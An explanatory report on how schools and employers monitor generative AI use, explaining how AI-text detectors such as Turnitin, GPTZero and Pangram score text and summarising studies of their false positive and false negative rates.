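# How schools and employers monitor the use of AI, and what the monitoring does

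## What do schools and employers monitor, and why?

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produces text, images or computer code in response to a typed request. Students use it for coursework and employees use it for emails, reports and code, but the finished work seldom shows how it was made. Schools, universities and employers therefore try to find out who uses AI, for what, and whether that use follows their rules. They inspect the finished text, record the writing process, or log the use of AI tools.

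The familiar way for schools to monitor AI use is to inspect finished text. An AI-text detector is a program that estimates, from the wording alone, whether a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) wrote a text. A flag is a result that labels a text as AI-written, whether or not it was. Typically, a student submits an essay through Canvas, a web platform that many colleges use to collect coursework, and a detector scans it before the instructor reads it. *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (Sharkey, 2026) describes colleges that increasingly connect Turnitin and Pangram, two commercial products, to Canvas for this purpose.

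Recording the process means gathering evidence while the work is being done. A teacher might ask a class to write in an online document that saves its version history, then check whether an essay was written over several evenings or pasted in all at once. Process evidence includes drafts, version histories and keystroke logs. CELT, the University of Kentucky's teaching centre, says in its 2026 guidance that the practice ranges from using dedicated software to informally checking earlier versions during marking.

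Logging is more typical of workplaces. A company that gives its staff a chatbot through a business account can record who used it and when, and sometimes what they typed. This is a form of electronic monitoring, the use of software to record what employees do, say or produce. With a log, the employer doesn't have to guess from writing style whether someone used AI, but the log covers only the tools and devices that the employer controls. It doesn't record what employees ask a chatbot through a personal account on their own phones. Staff use of AI tools that the employer has not approved is called unsanctioned AI use, or "shadow AI".

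These records can conflict. A log may show that an employee opened a chatbot but not whether the employee used any of its text in the report. A detector may also flag a report whose author never opened a chatbot.

### Why institutions want to know

A grade certifies that a student can do something, and employers and professional bodies can't rely on it if a chatbot can earn it. The main recent evidence in England is *Making AI work for students* (2026), which the Office for Students, the higher education regulator, produced with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. It draws on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, quotes its finding that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised. Students can complete many of these to a high standard with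 AI and little engagement of their own, sometimes in minutes. This is informed opinion about what students could do, and it doesn't show how many do it. The regulator has still acted on it. According to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026), it now expects universities to make their assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean tests without AI. Secure assessments are supervised, so that the institution knows who did the work and with what help.

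Another reason for monitoring is fairness to students who do their own work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) asked UK undergraduates how AI had affected their time at university. A few complained about classmates who used it: "They're scoring higher for not even doing their own work, it's not fair." Others said they did not use AI for their assignments but worried that a detector would flag them anyway. Fairness can therefore be a reason for or against monitoring, depending on how often the monitoring is wrong.

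Employers care less than schools about who wrote a sentence. Their most common worry is confidential data, because an employee who pastes a client's contract into a public chatbot has sent it to an outside company. Schools face a similar problem with AI detectors. CELT warns that an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector shares it with an outside organisation, and that the student must consent if the university has no agreement with that organisation. Employers also worry about money. They often pay for AI licences per user, and usage logs are an easy way to check whether staff use the tools, although the logs don't measure whether the work improved. Universities have begun to buy AI tools too. The share of students whose institution provides them rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent in 2025 and 38 per cent in 2026, according to Stephenson and Armstrong.

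### How many students use AI

The best figures over time come from that same survey, which the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, has run three times. For the 2026 edition, a polling firm questioned 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Ninety-four per cent said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89 per cent a year earlier and just over half in 2024.

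The 94 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it covers everything from asking about a difficult concept to faking a whole assignment. The most common use by some way was explaining concepts (61 per cent), and about half had used AI to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before including it in their work. Only 12 per cent had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment, up from 3 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

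Even the 12 per cent does not measure how many essays are AI-written, because Stephenson and Armstrong asked what students had ever done. Someone who pasted in one paragraph two years ago counts the same as someone who does it every week. Students also probably under-report it, since many universities punish it. The sponsor, Kortext, sells AI study tools, although it is hard to see how that would distort the answers to this question.

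Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, found that half of American students had used AI for school in the 2024–25 school year. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*, puts the figure at four in five, citing Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. Some of that gap may be growth, and some is surely due to differences in who was asked and what they were asked. Constantin also reports that half of schools have no AI policy at all. This complicates any kind of monitoring, because even when a teacher establishes that a pupil used AI, it is an offence only if the school has a rule against it.

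### From matched passages to a score

Schools had plagiarism checkers long before ChatGPT, but AI detectors work on a different principle. A plagiarism checker compares a student's text with a large store of web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and reports the passages that match. Both the teacher and the student can open the source, compare the passages, and see whether the student copied or merely quoted and forgot the quotation marks. Goldbach, who spent a decade building such tools, points out that this evidence held up in hearings because nobody could dispute a matching sentence and a publication date.

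A language model normally composes new sentences, so a detector has no original to find. It can only estimate whether a model wrote the text, based on how closely the wording resembles typical model output. The way results are displayed can obscure this uncertainty. As CELT notes, detectors often give an overall summary with a line-by-line breakdown, much like a plagiarism checker's report. But unlike a plagiarism checker, which links a highlighted line to a document, a detector gives readers nothing to check the line against.

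The score also doesn't show how a student used AI. The software may not distinguish between a paragraph that a chatbot wrote and one that a student drafted and then asked a chatbot to tidy. The second is AI-edited text, meaning that a person supplied the ideas and first draft and a model revised the wording. Many teachers would treat the two cases quite differently.

### Detectors from 2023 to 2026

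OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CELT dates the first AI detector to January 2023, although OpenAI had already published a classifier before then. On 31 January 2023 the company released a new one to the public that worked better on text from newer models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the tool caught 26 per cent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human-written ones. OpenAI told users not to base decisions mainly on it, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 for its "low rate of accuracy". Other companies continued to offer detectors, and by 2026 there were dozens. Some are more accurate than OpenAI's was. CELT advises against using detectors in assessment, but grants that some research finds some of them mostly effective on unaltered text written entirely by a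 model.

Universities have no common position on AI detectors. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) collects statements from several that have turned away from them. Yale's teaching centre does not endorse detectors, the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer one centrally, and Washington State University cancelled its contract in February. Sharkey describes other colleges building detectors into the page where students submit their work. People have also started to run detectors on professors' writing. Palmer's *What's Really Fueling Higher Ed's AI "Witch Hunt"?* (2026) reports that the provost of Dartmouth College resigned in October 2026 after a detector flagged some of his published writing and he admitted that a language model had helped him write. Palmer also reports that academics still disagree about where acceptable help from AI ends and dishonesty begins.

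The trend is clearer among American schoolteachers, who are using AI detectors more. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 43 per cent of teachers of grades 6 to 12 (roughly ages 11 to 18) said they regularly used a detector in 2024–25, up from 39 per cent the year before. Another 27 per cent had tried one, and the share who had never used one fell from 39 to 29 per cent. The likely motive is the extra burden of working out whether students had done their own work, which 71 per cent of teachers in the same survey agreed student AI use had created.

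Teachers can use AI detectors that their institution has not licensed, so a list of licence holders does not reliably show where detectors are used. Michigan Public (2025) carried a story about a pupil in Prince George's County, Maryland, whose teacher suspected AI use because of a detector's result. The teacher had used the detector independently, as the school district does not pay for detection software and advises staff not to rely on it.

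### Counting a detector's mistakes

Arguments about detectors often go wrong because people use the wrong percentage. Suppose, for example, that a college receives 1,000 essays, that a language model wrote 100 of them, and that the college checks them all with OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, which performs exactly as it did in OpenAI's own test.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
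| AI-written | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| Human-written | 81 | 819 | 900 |
| All essays | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 81 out of 900, or 9 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it does not flag, here 74 out of 100, or 74 per cent. The base rate is the share of all submitted texts that are AI-written, which the example assumes is 10 per cent. The flag rate is the share of texts that the detector flags in a set where nobody knows for certain who wrote them. For the college, that would be 107 out of 1,000 essays, or 10.7 per cent.

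In practice, the flag rate is the only one of these numbers that a college can measure directly from its own submissions, and it can be badly misleading. In the table it nearly equals the base rate, so the college might conclude that its detector works well, even though students wrote 81 of the 107 flagged essays themselves. The flag rate also changes little with the number of AI-written essays. If none of the 1,000 essays were AI-written, this detector would still flag 90, and if 200 were, it would flag 124.

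A detector's false positive rate applies only to human-written texts. Turnitin said at the launch of its detector that the rate was about 1 per cent. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt University applied this rate to the some 75,000 papers it had put through Turnitin in a year and calculated that about 750 pieces of honest work could have been flagged. That calculation counts every paper as human-written, which was nearly true because the papers dated from 2022 and ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023. Washington State University later did the same calculation for almost 150,000 assignments from a single term and got nearly 1,500. By then some of the assignments must have been AI-written, so that estimate is a little too high even if Turnitin's 1 per cent is right.

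Both error rates depend on the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text. Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer texts, both human-written and AI-written, so the false positive rate falls and the false negative rate rises. A vendor can therefore reach almost any false positive rate by adjusting the threshold, and the figure means little unless the vendor also states how much AI-written text the detector misses at the same setting. OpenAI chose a cautious threshold for its public tool, which marked a text as likely AI-written only when the classifier was very confident. The company warned that the classifier could be extremely confident and still wrong, especially on writing unlike its training data.

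## How does a detector decide that a text is AI-written?

A detector gives a text a score and compares it with a threshold. Detectors calculate this score in three main ways. Some measure how predictable the words are. Some compare several probabilities for the same text. Others, including most of the leading commercial products, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. The method matters in a dispute, because a teacher who tells a student that an essay was "too predictable" may be describing a calculation that the detector no longer does.

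### Word predictability

A language model predicts the next word. After "Hi there, I am an AI", for instance, "assistant" is a likely next word and "detector" an unlikely one. The example comes from GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, a help page from the company behind one of the best-known detectors. To score an essay, the software runs a language model over the finished text. At each point it looks up the probability that the model gave to the word the writer actually used. (Models really work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

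Perplexity combines these probabilities into a single number:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words, and $P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$ is the probability of word $i$ given the words before it. Suppose a model gives four successive words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, which average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had chosen each word from just under three equally likely options. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.02, the logarithms average −3.11 and the perplexity is about 22. A simple detector would flag the first text as AI-written but not the second.

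Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model, can help identify AI writing up to a point, because chatbots favour probable words, while people choose words for what they want to say. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured the difference in Czech with a small Llama model. Human texts from a national corpus had a typical perplexity of about 27, and GPT-4o's imitations of them about 8.5. But human-written Wikipedia articles scored about 11, and thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT about 10, much closer to the imitations than to the other human texts, so no single cut-off suits them all. Spelling mistakes raise perplexity because misspelt words are improbable. A tidy, formal writer's text can therefore look more machine-written than a careless writer's. There are also concerns that people writing in a second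 language may be wrongly flagged because their texts have low perplexity.

Early versions of GPTZero added a measure called burstiness, which is how much the level of surprise varies across a text. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero calculated the perplexity of each sentence using GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and took the standard deviation. Four sentences with perplexities of 28, 30, 32 and 30 have the same average as four with 10, 55, 15 and 40, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 for the first group and 18 for the second. The idea was that people mix predictable sentences with surprising ones, while a model's sentences are all about equally predictable.

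A common explanation of how detectors work is still that they measure perplexity and burstiness. GPTZero had half a million users in its first week in January 2023, according to Tian in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. The company dropped both measures that autumn and moved to a trained neural network. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, still described GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness.

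### Comparing probabilities

Perplexity on its own fails when the prompt is strange. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was ordinary chatbot prose, but few texts mention both capybaras and astrophysics, so its perplexity was well above the average for human writing. The prompt would make those words predictable, but a detector doesn't have it.

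Their detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related language models to correct for this. The software runs both over the text and calculates a ratio:

$$B = \frac{\text{log-perplexity of the text}}{\text{log-cross-perplexity of the two models}}$$

The top of the fraction is the average surprise of the words used, as above. The bottom is a baseline that measures how surprising one model's predictions for each position are to the other model. An odd topic raises both, so the ratio stays fairly steady. Human writing scores around 1, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901. The capybara text scored 0.73, so its words were 73 per cent as surprising as the baseline, measured on the log scale.

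A detector can also compare the text with altered versions of itself. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) made 100 altered copies of a text. For each copy, they blanked out two-word stretches at random until 15 per cent of the words were gone, then had another model fill the gaps. They compared the original's log probability with the average for the copies. Text from a model tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable, whereas changes to human writing can raise or lower its probability.

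Scoring a hundred copies is slow. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, leave the text as it is and draw alternative words that a model might have used at each position, 10,000 of them by default. The score is

$$\frac{\log p(\text{text}) - \text{mean } \log p(\text{alternatives})}{\text{standard deviation of } \log p(\text{alternatives})}$$

Fast-DetectGPT scores a text by how much more probable its word choices are than random draws from a language model, measured in standard deviations. The score is typically around 3 for machine-written text and near 0 for human text. A set of runs that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT four minutes.

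These methods don't need labelled examples of AI writing, but they do need scoring models that resemble the chatbots. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a competing detector company, found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed most texts from late-2025 models, and attributed this to the age of the scoring models. Its test of Binoculars used a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023. Researchers can substitute newer ones, as *SPADE* (2026) did with Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.

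### Learning from examples

A trained classifier learns from examples rather than from a theory about AI writing. Its developers collect many texts labelled "human" or "AI", feed them to a neural network, and adjust the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The network then gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Nobody wrote the rules that produce this score, so they are hard to inspect.

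The main danger is that the network learns a difference between the human and AI texts in its training data that has nothing to do with who wrote them. Adam and colleagues show examples from a dataset of scientific papers in which the human text was all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text had normal capitals. A classifier could score very well on that dataset by checking for capital letters and be useless on a student's essay.

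In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built the training data for Pangram's detector. They began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. For each essay in their training sample, they asked a language model for a suitable title, then for a new essay with that title and the same length, which they call a synthetic mirror. Because the two essays share a topic and a length, the classifier has to separate them by how they are written. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

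Adding more random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 for each type of text, probably because most of them were too easy. So Emi and Spero ran the classifier over the large pool of human writing to find texts that it wrongly flagged. They added a sample of these and a new mirror of each to the training set, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until the classifier stopped improving. This method, called hard negative mining, cut the false positive rate about a hundredfold in Pangram's own tests.

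The method needs a lot of human writing, which is a problem for schools. In July 2024, Pangram had 15 million reviews to search for the detector's mistakes but only 23,000 pieces of student writing. That was too few for this step, so Emi and Spero left student writing out of it. The product has changed since then, and Epoch AI tested version 3.3.2.

Trained classifiers don't seem to be measuring perplexity indirectly. Al Ali and colleagues looked at whether detectors' outputs rose and fell with predictability among texts of the same origin, and concluded that current detectors can work well without relying on it. What they measure instead is less clear and differs between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts before and after a professional editor revised them. The edits lowered the AI scores from two trained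 classifiers, MAGE and RADAR, but raised those from Fast-DetectGPT.

### From a score to a verdict

According to Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023), its software divides a paper into overlapping segments of a few hundred words, so that it can judge each sentence in context, and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. A later Turnitin guide says that the software labels every sentence above a threshold as AI, and that the document's score is the percentage of sentences with that label. A result of 40 per cent therefore means that two-fifths of the sentences scored above the threshold, though it is easy to misread as a 40 per cent chance that a model wrote the essay. A sentence just above the threshold counts as much as one that scored close to 1. The percentage covers only continuous prose, according to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, so it may not describe the whole submission.

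Turnitin shows the teacher an asterisk instead of any score between 1 and 19 per cent, because it found more false positives in that range. In an essay of 50 sentences, ten above the threshold would show as 20 per cent, and nine would show as an asterisk.

Turnitin raised its minimum length from 150 words to 300 in May 2023 because its detector is more accurate on longer texts, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). *Canvas*, a guide from the University of Wisconsin–Superior, also gives a maximum of 30,000 words. Short texts are hard to judge because a single word can change their perplexity a lot. If one word in the first four-word example had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the perplexity would rise from 2.8 to 7.5. In a 400-word text with the same pattern, that change would raise it by only about 0.03.

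Results for single sentences are weaker for much the same reason. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* suggests that staff use the result for a whole piece of work rather than the results for individual sentences. Turnitin also had to change how it counts sentences at the beginning and end of a document to reduce false positives there, so a highlighted introduction is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote it.

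GPTZero calculates separate results for sentences and for the whole document, and classifies documents as human, AI or mixed. Adam and colleagues added the mixed class because "50% AI" is ambiguous with only two classes. It could mean high confidence that a model wrote half the text, or a 50% chance that a model wrote all of it. GPTZero also reports low-confidence AI and mixed results as "human", because a false accusation can do serious harm.

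GPTZero may label a student's own essay "AI" if the student used a chatbot to correct it. The detector has a label for such AI-edited text, "polished", but this is a subdivision of the AI class, and when the detector is not confident about the subdivision, it uses the broader label. For training, GPTZero defines "polished" by how many characters the model changed. It discards examples with too few changes, which look human, and examples with so many that a model could have written them without the student's draft. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates the amount of editing word by word, but the total can be the same for light corrections throughout an essay as for one heavily rewritten section.

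Researchers do not agree on how to count a "mixed" verdict. Epoch AI knew that each of its test passages was entirely human or entirely AI, so it counted a mixed verdict on an AI passage as a miss. If it had counted those verdicts as detections, Pangram's false negative rate on AI text that imitated a particular author would have fallen from 10.1 to 6.1 per cent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which looked for AI-written pages among search-engine citations, added the mixed score to the AI score and classified a page as AI if the sum exceeded the human score. That turned 14 of Pangram's 17 mixed verdicts into "AI" and three into "human". A school that receives a mixed verdict also has to decide how to treat it, usually without knowing anything about how the text was written.

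### What a score cannot show

A detector has no source to point to, so it relies on how closely a text resembles AI writing, and a text can do so for other reasons. Binoculars gives the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside its AI range, because language models have largely memorised it. Hans and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how likely it is that a similar model could have produced the text, which does not establish that one did. GPTZero can highlight the sentences that most affected its result, which explains the calculation but adds no independent evidence about who wrote them.

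Watermarks could be better evidence. In the scheme Emi and Spero describe, the chatbot favours words from a secret "green" list. If the list held half of all words, someone who didn't know it would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, and would be very unlikely to reach 140 by chance. But only the company that controls a model can add a watermark or keep a searchable record of everything the model writes. Schools can't make every company do either, and students can use openly available models that have no watermark. Emi and Spero called watermark-based detection impractical in 2024 for these reasons, and because another model can remove the watermark by paraphrasing the text. A school therefore can't treat a missing watermark as evidence that a student wrote the text.

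Detectors also cannot show whose ideas a text contains. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) uses test texts that separate the origin of a draft from its later rewriting. They include purely human texts, purely AI texts, human drafts refined by a model, and AI drafts that a person or a tool has reworked to sound human. Even the origin of the draft is only a rough guide to whose ideas it contains. A student who takes a whole argument from a chatbot and writes it up in their own words may go undetected, while one who works out the argument alone and asks a chatbot to write it up will probably be flagged.

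A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of cheating. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the threshold at which each of four detectors best separated human from AI writing. If the scores were true probabilities for an equal mix of the two, the best threshold would be 0.5. For Pangram, one of the four, it ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. Part of this variation is harmless, because many thresholds work equally well when a detector separates the two groups almost perfectly, but a teacher still can't treat the score as a probability.

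GPTZero adjusts its scores to bring its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. On its own test texts, the average gap shrank from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Even a perfect adjustment would stay accurate only on a similar mix of texts, and a flag is less likely to be right when few students use AI. Whether a student cheated also depends on what the teacher allowed, which no detector can work out from the wording. Turnitin says that its tool does not determine misconduct, and Emi and Spero strongly discourage using Pangram as the only evidence of it.

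## How often are detectors wrong?

Error rates depend mainly on how the text was written. The leading commercial detectors now flag very little of what people write without help, and they catch nearly everything that a model writes from a simple request. Their accuracy is much harder to judge on text that a person drafted and a model revised. Some published error rates for such text reach 80 per cent, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error.

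### Unedited human writing

To measure a false positive rate, researchers need texts that certainly contain no AI writing, so they usually use ones written before ChatGPT. For their 2025 audit, Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages from before 2020: extracts from novels, résumés, news articles, blog posts and two kinds of customer review. Four models of the time (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of about the same length to every passage. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI had trained to recognise the output of GPT-2. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector flagged.

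| Human text | Average length (words) | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel extracts | 967 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| News articles | 460 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Blog posts | 199 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |

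The commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1 per cent of the longer texts and up to 2.4 per cent of the reviews. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 3.3 per cent and Pangram up to 2.5 per cent, while Originality.ai returned errors for some of them. Shorter texts seem more likely to be wrongly flagged, although a novel and an Amazon review differ in much more than length. RoBERTa flagged more than half of the human passages in five of the six categories, so it is useless for judging anyone's work.

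These figures show the detectors close to their best, because Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds to each kind of text. A school can't do this, because it doesn't know which of its essays were written by AI. It could instead decide how many false positives it will tolerate and set the threshold accordingly, which Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap. But the false positive rates were low even without tuning. With a threshold of 0.5 for every text, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent and GPTZero flagged 0.7 per cent.

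Epoch AI ran a similar test on the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022, by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero's May 2026 model flagged none of them. Originality.ai's Turbo 3.0.2 flagged 19, or 4 per cent. Of those, 16 were fiction, which is about one in ten of the fiction passages.

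A detector that wrongly flagged none of 495 human texts may still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of human texts overall, it would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 495. The uncertainty is a little wider still, because the passages come in groups of five by the same author.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the same version of Pangram on a larger sample of 5,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one, a false positive rate of 0.02 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that ends at 0.11 per cent. *Synthetic Sources?* found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a public benchmark. This is weaker evidence because developers can easily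 train on a benchmark once it is public, as Pangram's *Model card* points out.

The main gap in this evidence is the lack of student writing. Novelists, well-known bloggers and scientists published in PNAS are practised writers, and many of them had editors. The closest match to student work is in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which found very low false positive rates for both products on applicants' essays from before ChatGPT, but much higher rates when a "mixed" verdict counted as a flag. Nakajima and Mizuno also cite earlier research that found higher rates for people writing in a second language, and Park and colleagues found that even a human editor's revisions can change a detector's score.

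### Text that a model has edited

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested how detectors score text that a person wrote and a model then improved. The study used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: a revision based on the abstract alone, a revision with the full article for context, and a new abstract written from the article alone. Karr and colleagues scored all the abstracts with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero and counted any score of 0.50 or more as a flag.

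| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Revised from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Revised with the article for context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Nobody could have used a chatbot to write the 2013–15 abstracts, so the zeros in the top row are false positive rates. The 14.9 and 8.9 per cent beside them are only flag rates, because nobody recorded which of the 336 abstracts from 2023–25 were written with AI. Pangram flagged about 50 of them. Its false positive rate was 14.9 per cent if people wrote all 336 without AI, but zero if AI was used in all 50 that it flagged.

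AI use probably explains most of these flags. The same detectors flagged none of the older abstracts, and Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that the share of model-modified content in computer science papers was as high as 22 per cent by September 2024. The differences between fields are odd, though. Pangram flagged 2.1 per cent of the recent abstracts in chemistry, 9.6 per cent in computer science, 24.1 per cent in political science and 26.6 per cent in theology. GPTZero's rates were lower but followed a similar pattern.

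Karr and colleagues found that scores rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, and they warn of higher flag rates outside the sciences. But their analysis pooled human originals with model rewrites, so it can't show that long words cause honest authors to be flagged. Theology abstracts presumably contained long words in 2013 too, yet neither detector flagged any of the 74 older ones. Theologians may have taken up chatbots more than chemists had, or academic prose may have drifted towards the way chatbots write. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, suggests that such a drift is happening in human writing generally.

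The second row will probably be the most quoted result. In it, the detectors flagged between 38 and 80 per cent of the revised abstracts. Karr and colleagues call these revisions light and treat them as a stand-in for permitted help, which is generous given what the model was instructed to do. It had to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes, and it was not limited to correcting grammar. It could have replaced most of the sentences, and Karr and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check how small the edits were.

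Whether flagging an AI-rewritten text is a mistake depends on whether the teacher allows AI rewriting. Pangram flagged 80 per cent of the recent texts of this kind. Karr and colleagues report that figure both as the share of offenders caught, if rewriting is forbidden, and as the share of students wrongly accused, if it is allowed.

Moving the threshold does not help much. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the share of recent revised abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85 to 80 per cent, and the share GPTZero flagged from 49 to 48 per cent, because few of the texts scored in between.

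Some older evidence covers smaller changes. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human texts that language models had polished to different degrees. After edits that the paper classes as extremely minor, ZeroGPT flagged 32 per cent of the texts, Pangram 43 per cent and GPTZero 65 per cent. Those edits came from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that may well have made clumsier changes than a student would get today. GLTR, an older free detector, flagged 52 per cent of the texts that Llama 2 had minimally edited but only 34 per cent of those that the newer DeepSeek-V3 had. The commercial detectors have also changed since, so the exact percentages are out of date. It is still worrying that every detector in the study flagged more minimally edited texts than untouched ones.

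Ordinary grammar correction seems to be safer. Turnitin reports that in its own tests, corrections from Grammarly and similar programs did not lead to flags "in most cases", but it gives no rate in that statement. The company also warns that its detector will probably flag text from Grammarly's generative features, such as paraphrasing and drafting, so a student's risk of being flagged may depend on which features they use.

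Pangram tries to account for edited text by reporting degrees of AI assistance. In version 3.3, a score up to 0.25 means human, from 0.25 to 0.5 lightly AI-assisted, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher AI. If version 3.2 used the same bands, some of the texts that Karr and colleagues counted as flagged fell in Pangram's "moderately AI-assisted" band. The bands are more informative than a yes or no, but they are rough. According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98 percent accuracy*, the company concedes that the boundaries between them are "more of an art than a science". The four-way breakdown is a paid feature, so a teacher with a free account sees a simplified result.

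### Text that a model has written

Plain chatbot output is the easiest text for detectors to catch. Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro short, basic prompts and collected 297 passages. Pangram missed none of them, Originality.ai missed one, and GPTZero missed two.

The detectors did worse when the models imitated a particular author, missing between 10 and 18 per cent of passages. Most of those misses were in scientific writing, where each detector missed roughly a quarter of the passages, compared with 5 per cent or less in fiction. Results vary widely for text reworked to avoid detection. Pangram caught at least 95 per cent of it in the 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, but in the 2026 test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero both missed about 96 per cent or more.

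In the 2025 audit, Originality.ai's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of threshold. It missed at most 4.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4's writing in any category when thresholds were tuned to each kind of text, but 37 per cent when the threshold was fixed at 0.5, even though the texts and scores were the same. Pangram and GPTZero were much less sensitive to the threshold, and at 0.5 neither missed more than 3 per cent of any model's output.

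Misses are also more common in very short passages. Among passages of under 50 words, GPTZero missed 12 per cent of Claude Opus 4's Amazon reviews and 17 per cent of its restaurant reviews. It missed 44 per cent of the model's news passages but, judging by the percentages, there were only nine of these.

The newly written abstracts in the study by Karr and colleagues were harder to catch than Epoch AI's passages. Pangram missed about 3 per cent of them and GPTZero about 15 per cent. The abstracts' length could explain this, since they averaged about 180 words and gave the detectors less than half as much text to work with. So could the prompts, which included a whole human-written article and instructions to write natural prose. A student's prompt that includes lecture notes and a reading list may be closer to these than to Epoch AI's basic prompts.

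### What Turnitin claims

None of these tests included Turnitin, the detector that many students face. The company says it keeps its false positive rate for whole documents under 1 per cent. Before each update, it checks this on more than 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. With a sample that large, chance would barely affect the measured rate, but Turnitin reports it only as "less than 1%", which could mean 0.9 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

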